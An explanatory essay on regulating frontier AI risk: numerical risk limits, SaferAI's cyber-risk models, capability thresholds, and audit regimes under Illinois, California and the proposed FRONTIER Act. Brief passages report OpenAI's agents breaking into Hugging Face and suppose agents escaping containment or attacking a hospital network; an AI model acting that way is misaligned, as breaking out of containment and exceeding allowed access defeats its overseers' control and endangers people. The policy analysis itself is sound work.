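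The other worry is that assessors won't understand what they are reading. A fluent 200-page argument could convince an official who knows little about machine learning or virology, but the same official could hardly misread a score of 89% against a pass mark of 90%. Koessler and colleagues add that no single party has all the relevant knowledge, because companies know what their models can do and governments have the intelligence about who might attack. This is a good reason to let officials test claims and add their own evidence, whoever does the reviewing. Safety cases are also less useful to a country that can't recruit assessors with enough expertise, and a simple numerical test may serve it better, even if the test is crude.

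### A ceiling on yearly risk

An assessor would have an easier job if the law defined "safe enough" as a number. British nuclear regulation comes close. Koessler and colleagues report that it treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator above the upper limit therefore can't use the cost of precautions to justify the risk.

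Regulators have mostly copied these figures from other industries or countries, or based them on risks that people already accept, such as driving. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which Britain's limits for transporting dangerous substances were 1 in 10,000 a year (unacceptable) and 1 in a million (acceptable). The corresponding Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels were 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. The Swiss limits were 100,000 times stricter, which would be hard to justify by the difference in activities alone.

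A legislature that borrowed a limit would also have to say what it applies to. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, and now have a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. For AI, the choice between a limit per model and one for the whole industry matters more. If developers released 30 frontier models a year and each added a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, every model would meet a per-model limit of 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one catastrophe from a decade of releases would be about 3%.

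Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the risk that AI adds to dangers that exist without it, such as hacking. But they are unsure whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If it does, each company can use its rivals' recklessness to excuse its own. This problem also arose with Claude Fable 5.

### From a benchmark score to an estimate of damage

To apply such a limit, someone has to turn test scores into a probability of harm. The most detailed public attempt for hacking comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each estimates yearly economic damage as

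> number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The risk model calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network, moving through it and encrypting files, because the team assumed that an attacker has to complete them all. The team first used crime statistics, case studies and expert review to estimate each number for a world without useful AI. It then asked how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

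The researchers took their measure of task difficulty from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot, illustrates the procedure. An expert learns that a model can solve a Cybench task called "Unbreakable" and raises the estimated chance of success at writing malware by 5%. In the full study, nine experts did this for one attack scenario, discussed their differences and estimated again. The researchers also used language models in the role of experts to produce estimates on a larger scale.

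In a hypothetical example of the calculation, a ransomware attack has four steps, which succeed 40%, 50%, 50% and 20% of the time without AI. Multiplying these rates gives the whole attack a 2% chance of success. If AI raises the last rate to 30%, the chance rises to 3%.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 240 |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 75 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
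| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $100 million | $324 million |

Each change in the table looks modest, but together they more than triple the damage. Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each figure in the right-hand column is within a factor of two of the truth, and that their errors are independent and symmetrical on a ratio scale. The 90% range for the total would then be about $81 million to $1.3 billion. Murray and colleagues found that experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. If the three quantities in the table were uncertain by a factor of five instead of two, the range would be roughly $18 million to $5.7 billion. A legal limit of $1 billion would fall inside both ranges.

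The study fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers, draws from these distributions many times and adds up the results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the general method. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage. Murray and colleagues call their results tentative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

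Part of the uncertainty comes from the benchmarks. Neither tests social engineering, which is important in phishing. The estimate also stops rising once a model solves every task, even if later models are more capable. And the calculation assumes that attackers have full use of the model's abilities, through either a jailbreak or a downloaded copy, so guardrails don't lower the estimate. A regulator could use it to see how much danger the guardrails have to prevent, but would need something like Clymer's uplift model to estimate how much they do prevent.

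Critics of quantified risk complain that it presents guesses as measurements. A minister who hears "$324 million" may well forget the range. Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when one calls a risk "moderate" and another calls it "serious". This reply is convincing for research but less so for compliance, where somebody gains from a low figure. The language models, for instance, produced lower totals than the human experts, with apparently greater confidence, so a company that could choose its estimators would have a reason to choose the models.

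*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes similar work in biology, a paper by Righetti that uses historical studies, expert opinion and forecasting to turn capability test results into estimates of the probability of bioterrorism and the damage it would cause. There have been far fewer bioterrorism attacks than ransomware attacks, so these estimates presumably depend even more on opinion.

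### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

Because the estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues would not let a risk limit decide by itself whether a company may release a model. They would use it to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a panel produces these invented estimates for a model without safeguards:

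| What the model can help a novice do | Added chance per year | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Find the relevant published papers | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100,000 |
| Work out why a laboratory step failed | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5 million to 1 in 500 |
| Plan and complete the whole process | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5 |

A regulator using the central estimates would require safeguards only for models that reach the last row. A more cautious regulator would use the top of each range and require them from the second row onward. In both cases, the debate about probabilities happens once, before any particular model is at stake, and a tester then only has to find out what the model can do. A model's capabilities are also uncertain, but far less so than the yearly chance of an attack.

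Without a numerical risk limit, a company may set its threshold for hacking at a much higher level of risk than its threshold for biology and never notice. This could happen under the EU's Code of Practice, which lets providers choose their own risk tiers. A common limit would give officials a basis for calling a tier too lenient. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limit, since companies now decide it implicitly every time they release a model.

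Koessler and colleagues would also let risk estimates trigger some requirements directly, though not block a model on their own. An estimate above the limit could oblige a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests with outsiders. Companies would still have an incentive to produce low estimates. To weaken it, they suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor can skew the total estimate. Officials might still have to make their own estimates. Koessler and colleagues would give the limits more weight if methods for estimating risk become more reliable.

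OpenAI has moved towards shared rules based on capability thresholds, but has not tied those thresholds to a risk limit. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on the company's behalf for mandatory federal requirements and common "safety bars" for slowing or stopping development, but did not define the bars. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went a little further, proposing that companies be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI would define the levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations.

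Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gives to each actual next token, so a lower figure means better prediction. It is a flawed legal measure, even though it is a single number that a computer can calculate exactly, because it depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, e^−300. A model that divides the passage into 130 tokens has a perplexity of about 10, while one that divides it into 200 tokens has a perplexity of about 4.5, although it predicts the passage no better.

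There are corrections for that problem, but InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning an attack without crossing the limit. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

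## Independent audits: Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act

A developer that sets its own risk thresholds and then reports that it has stayed below them is judging its own work. In 2026 legislators in Illinois, California and Washington tried to introduce outside review. Their texts use similar words for two different kinds: a conformance audit, which checks whether a developer did what its own framework says, and an adequacy assessment, which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough to control the risk.

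Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each model on 200 biology questions before release, and to add an extra filter to any model that scores 60% or more. Its latest model scores 57%, so the company releases it without the filter. A conformance auditor would find the test records, recalculate the score and confirm that the test came before the release. Two such auditors would nearly always agree that the company had kept its promise.

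An adequacy assessor would have to judge whether the company's 60% limit is too high and whether the questions cover what a weapon-maker needs to know. The assessor might also point out that, with 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 64%, so the model's true score could be above the limit. Two good assessors could easily disagree about whether to add the filter.

### Illinois's annual audit

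Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028 they must publish a framework and hire a third party every year to audit their "compliance with the requirements of this Section".

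That section requires a framework covering ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models. It also requires a public report on each new model and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because the section requires the company to follow its framework, the auditor has to check whether the company kept its own commitments as well as whether it met the other statutory requirements.

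For one of the ten subjects, the company must describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model. The auditor checks only that the company described such a review and carried it out. The company would still comply if its staff reviewed a weak filter and decided that it was adequate.

The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied". Suppose a framework requires a safety manager's signature before each of 400 internal deployments. An auditor who checks 59 deployments at random and finds a signature for each can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the 400 signatures are missing. The non-determinism of the company's models doesn't affect this result, because the records don't change between readings. The law doesn't specify whether a company with 5% of its signatures missing has substantially complied.

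Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted people with expertise in frontier model safety, but it doesn't require a licence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. A developer that dislikes the report can still hire a different auditor the following year, which gives an auditor who wants repeat business a reason to avoid displeasing it.

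The developer must show the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can ban note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask for the report but are entitled only to a redacted version, so they may have to rely on the auditor's account of whatever the developer has redacted.

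A company that fails to follow the framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A critical report isn't itself a violation, but it could give the attorney general evidence of one. California has no comparable source of evidence under SB 53.

The value of that evidence depends on how thorough the audit was. A week in a reading room and a year of access to live records could both count as an audit under the Illinois law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish them. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited period. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. A legislature could require one of these levels by law, much as it could specify a confidence level for a statistical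 test. Either requirement would help show how far to trust the result, but the legislature would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### California's rules for auditors

Illinois requires frontier developers to hire an auditor but doesn't license auditors. Two California laws, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulate auditors but don't require frontier developers to hire one.

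The first law, SB 813, creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. Each applicant must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider the applicant's expertise and independence from the companies it assesses, but the law sets no safety level that models must reach.

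An IVO could do more than a conformance audit, because the law defines an IVO by its ability to assess risk. But no developer has to hire one. The main incentive to do so is that a court hearing a claim about harm from an AI system must treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use such an audit to help show that it took reasonable care.

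Earlier versions were more ambitious. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes one that would have protected developers from civil claims over a model if a private body had certified it. This would have given developers a powerful incentive both to seek certification and to choose the most lenient certifier. A later version, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have had a state commission publish minimum compliance standards and stricter "advanced safety standards". Without these standards, the IVOs have no official state measure of safety to apply.

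Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called the signing a message that California "is taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks". This seems premature, since his own office describes the framework as voluntary and the state has yet to write the criteria for designating an IVO.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates who may sell a "covered AI audit". SB 813 uses that term for an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, which makes it close to a conformance audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer or conduct one from January 2029 without registering with the state. Registered auditors must sign their reports and avoid interests that would impair their independence. They also can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped them from taking such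 a job for 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to discourage them from trying to please a future employer.

The law exempts licensed accountants from some of these duties if they meet certain conditions. This makes sense for conformance audits, because accountants spend much of their time checking whether companies follow their own procedures, but that experience wouldn't qualify them to judge whether a biology test is hard enough.

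### Auditing without agreed standards

Business groups object that auditors have no standards to audit against. One trade group complains that companies get "all liability and no standards". At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature, saying that AI auditing lacks objective standards and any professional framework for judging auditors. According to Citizen Portal, she warned that a registry without clear standards "will breed distrust".

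The complaint is weaker than it sounds against conformance audits, because an auditor in Illinois can check the developer against the framework the developer wrote. Liability is also limited, since only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois law and a penalty of $3 million is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. The complaint is much stronger against adequacy assessments, because no profession has agreed on how safe a frontier model should be or how to determine whether one meets that standard.

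The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported AB 1405, answered at the same hearing that businesses could not work without audited financial statements. In the United States, those audits came before many of the detailed accounting rules that a critic could cite as a difference between financial and AI auditing. Accountants had few formal standards when Congress passed laws in 1933 and 1934 that led to compulsory audits for companies selling shares to the public. In 1938 investigators found that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented roughly $20 million of its assets, including inventory its auditors had never seen. The profession then made it standard practice to observe the counting of inventory.

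That history supports starting audits before the standards are complete, since auditors learned what to check partly by doing audits. It also shows that people can be harmed while auditors learn. Investors in McKesson & Robbins lost money, but a missed danger in a frontier model could kill people. A regulator would want AI auditors to learn from near misses rather than disasters, so it would need to hear about them.

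Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". She sees the California laws as groundwork for later audit requirements.

### The FRONTIER Act's two reviews

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), the most ambitious American proposal, would require both kinds of review. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and license IVOs.

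The bill's duties depend on a company's revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, would need an annual conformance audit on terms very close to those in Illinois. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would need the same audit and would also have to retain an IVO to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

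| | Who must have it | What the outsider decides | Measured against | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Whether the company complied | The Act and the company's own framework | A competent third party with no financial interest in the company |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | How risky a system is | Metrics the IVO proposes | An IVO designated by the state |
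| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Large developers | Whether the company complied | The company's own framework | A competent third party with no financial interest in the company |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Very large developers | Whether safeguards are adequate | Benefits and catastrophic risk, using metrics the IVO proposes | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |

The federal minimum requirements would partly fix a weakness of SB 53, which is that it rewards companies for making vague promises. The under secretary could, for example, require every company to name its tests and set numerical thresholds in its framework. A conformance audit would then be more useful, although the company would still choose the numbers.

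Under the revenue conditions, a laboratory that spent $5 billion training a model but had sold almost nothing would not count as a large developer, so it would need neither review. Its model could still be dangerous, because someone could steal it or it could escape the laboratory's control.

### Benefits that outweigh the risk

An IVO would have to decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Unlike the EU's AI Act, which leaves "acceptable" undefined, the bill explains what this means. The safeguards must be adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. If a benefit worth V arrives with probability q, and a catastrophe costing L occurs with probability P, the condition is roughly

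> q × V > P × L.

A non-deterministic model can meet this condition, because the bill doesn't require P to be zero. The definition also requires the assessor to weigh all the model's benefits against its whole catastrophic risk. The Hand formula for reasonable care instead weighs the burden of one extra precaution against the harm it would prevent.

Suppose a model has expected benefits of $10 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $4 billion, and $50 million of extra security would halve that loss. Hand's formula requires the extra security because it costs less than the $2 billion of expected harm it prevents. Under the bill's definition, the model passes without the extra security because its expected benefits already exceed its expected loss, so the definition allows more avoidable danger in more useful models.

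The comparison also covers all of a model's benefits but only some of its risks. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An IVO would therefore leave out a thousand separate accidents that each killed one person. The bill doesn't define the benefits, so an IVO would have to decide whether to include the developer's profits or only the gains to everyone else, and whether a model deserves credit for medical research that a rival's model could do equally well.

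### Two verifiers, one model

The bill's comparison is unambiguous once the numbers are known, but each IVO would estimate them with its own methods. To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan listing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The under secretary would license the IVO only after finding every element of the plan adequate.

Suppose two licensed IVOs assess the same model. They agree that it will bring benefits of $2 billion over the next year and that a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. The first puts the chance of a catastrophe that year at 1 in 100, so the expected loss is $5 billion and the model fails. The second puts it at 1 in 10,000, so the expected loss is $50 million and the model passes. The break-even probability is 1 in 250.

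This could happen even if both IVOs are competent. Each might multiply four estimates: how many groups try to misuse the model, how likely they are to get past its guardrails, how likely its help is to be good enough, and how likely the attack is to succeed. If the first IVO's figure is a little over three times the second's at every step, its final estimate is 100 times higher. More testing could narrow the disagreement about the guardrails but not about the number of attackers, on which SaferAI's experts also differed widely.

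The verdict is just as sensitive to the other two numbers:

| Expected benefits | Cost of a catastrophe | Verdict at 1 in 100 | Verdict at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $500 billion | Fails | Passes |
| $10 billion | $500 billion | Passes | Passes |
| $2 billion | $50 trillion | Fails | Fails |

The bill lets developers choose their own IVO. A developer that can find out roughly how each IVO works has a reason to choose the one with the lowest risk estimates. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The bill would require rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry. These measures would help against bribery and shared ownership, but an honest IVO with an optimistic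 method could still attract the most customers.

The under secretary could limit this. The bill requires minimum standards for assessments, which could include common assumptions about attackers. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to check a finding. In the example, though, a second opinion would only reveal the disagreement, and someone would still have to decide which IVO was right.

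Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and campaigns for it, argues that this flexibility is an advantage because the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. It wants Congress to set one public standard and let competing verifiers improve their methods. This is a good argument against writing a particular test into a statute. But two verifiers can apply the same standard and reach opposite verdicts, as they do here, and competition will improve their methods only if somebody can tell which is better.

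*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal, includes a common hazard scale, which could at least make assessments easier to compare. If every IVO had to rate a model on the same scale by the same criteria, officials could see whether two IVOs disagreed about what the model can do or about how likely people are to misuse it. The government could then require certain safeguards at each level, as it could with capability thresholds.

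### How a verifier would lose its licence

The bill's main defence against lenient IVOs is the threat to revoke their licences. Grounds include a misleading plan, a loss of independence and methods that have become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of acceptable risk mitigation, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the model fell short because the developer hadn't made them.

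Fathom says that this makes verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". For catastrophes, however, the outcomes would be almost useless as a check. If a model runs for a year without causing one, that is what both IVOs in the example expected, since even the pessimistic one thought it 99% likely. To get evidence favouring the lower estimate by 20 to 1, the government would need n catastrophe-free years of a model in service, where

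> (0.9999/0.99)^n = 20.

The answer is about 301 model-years, or some 30 years with ten equally risky models in service. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the higher estimate by 100 to 1, but it would come too late to be useful for finding bad verifiers.

Near misses would be more helpful, and the bill requires developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours. Illinois and California require a report only if the loss of control causes death or injury. If an IVO had approved a company's containment and the company's AI agents then broke out repeatedly, officials would have good reason to doubt the IVO's methods. But to revoke the licence on the ground that the model fell short, they would still have to show that its risks outweighed its benefits, so they would have to make the disputed estimate themselves. It might be easier to show that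 the IVO's methods were obsolete.

The bill protects an IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except where the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A company that lost $2 billion because an IVO deliberately ignored a flaw couldn't sue the IVO if nobody was hurt. Supporters could argue that without this protection nobody would apply for a licence, because no insurer would cover a small organisation against losses on this scale. But the protection means that losing its licence is almost the only penalty a negligent IVO could face.

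The exception for ignored recommendations would also affect how IVOs write their reports. An IVO that recommends twenty corrections is safer than one that recommends only the two it considers essential, because the developer will probably leave some of the twenty undone. But an IVO that wants customers has an incentive to recommend fewer. Nobody can know in advance which incentive would be stronger, but either would make the report a less honest account of what the IVO believes.

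### When a model falls short

An IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about the recommendations. The IVO would then have a week to give its opinion of that response. A developer that refused access or failed to respond could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

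But the bill's section on IVOs doesn't explicitly require the developer to carry out the recommendations or withdraw a model that fails. A developer could reply on time that it disagreed and keep selling the model. The bill asks for the under secretary's rules to include provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action", so the rules might make some corrections compulsory, but the bill doesn't describe those circumstances. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

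The bill lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and an IVO that finds such a risk must refer it within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the secretary could renew a final order with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

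Under these rules, Anthropic would have had much more information to respond to when the government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June. The secretary would have had to explain the danger, describe any correction that could remove it and state the conditions for lifting the order. The bill would also make this process the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That provision might not have prevented the June order, because officials could have cited some other national security ground. It would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give emergency powers to a different department, so Congress would have to reconcile the two bills.

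However, the trigger is poorly defined. The bill describes an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk only has to be a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so any released model that poses one arguably poses a present one. A court would probably read the phrase more narrowly, because otherwise "imminent" would add nothing, but the text contains no probability or deadline to help it decide how narrowly.

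Under Anthropic's draft law, the AEGIS Act, a court would order the halt when a risk is imminent. A judge who hears both sides before a model goes offline is less likely than a cabinet secretary to act on a rumour or a political grudge. But a court may be too slow if AI agents are already attacking a hospital network, and judges know less than a specialist department about whether an attack technique is new. Under either proposal, whoever decides would still need to know how likely and how near a disaster must be to count as imminent.

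### Congress after the elections

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. Its co-sponsors split the draft into 11 bills because up to eight House committees would have had to consider the full version. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

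Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had wanted the committee to start amending the bill in September. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he also wanted it to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The annual audit could check compliance with such a requirement if developers had to write their containment measures into their frameworks. The IVO would have to judge whether the containment was strong enough.

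The main political dispute has been about state laws. The June draft would have blocked states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the plan drew scrutiny from consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation. The version introduced in July would stop states from setting their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says this version targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed it before 2028, the first compulsory audit in Illinois might never take place.

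In November Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan outlined a revised version of her bill on 19 November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

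Letting stricter state laws survive would answer the main objection to the bill, but officials would have to decide which law is stricter. Illinois covers only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, while the July bill's annual audit would also cover smaller companies that spend heavily on AI. But the auditor in Illinois checks duties the legislature wrote as well as the company's framework. A company could reasonably argue that either law is stricter, and might have to pay for both audits until a court decided.

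The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, unless both houses pass it first. Trahan could then introduce her version in a House with a Democratic majority. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to proceed, it would need at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed it, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, so losing Obernolte's support could hurt the bill's chances despite the Democratic majority.
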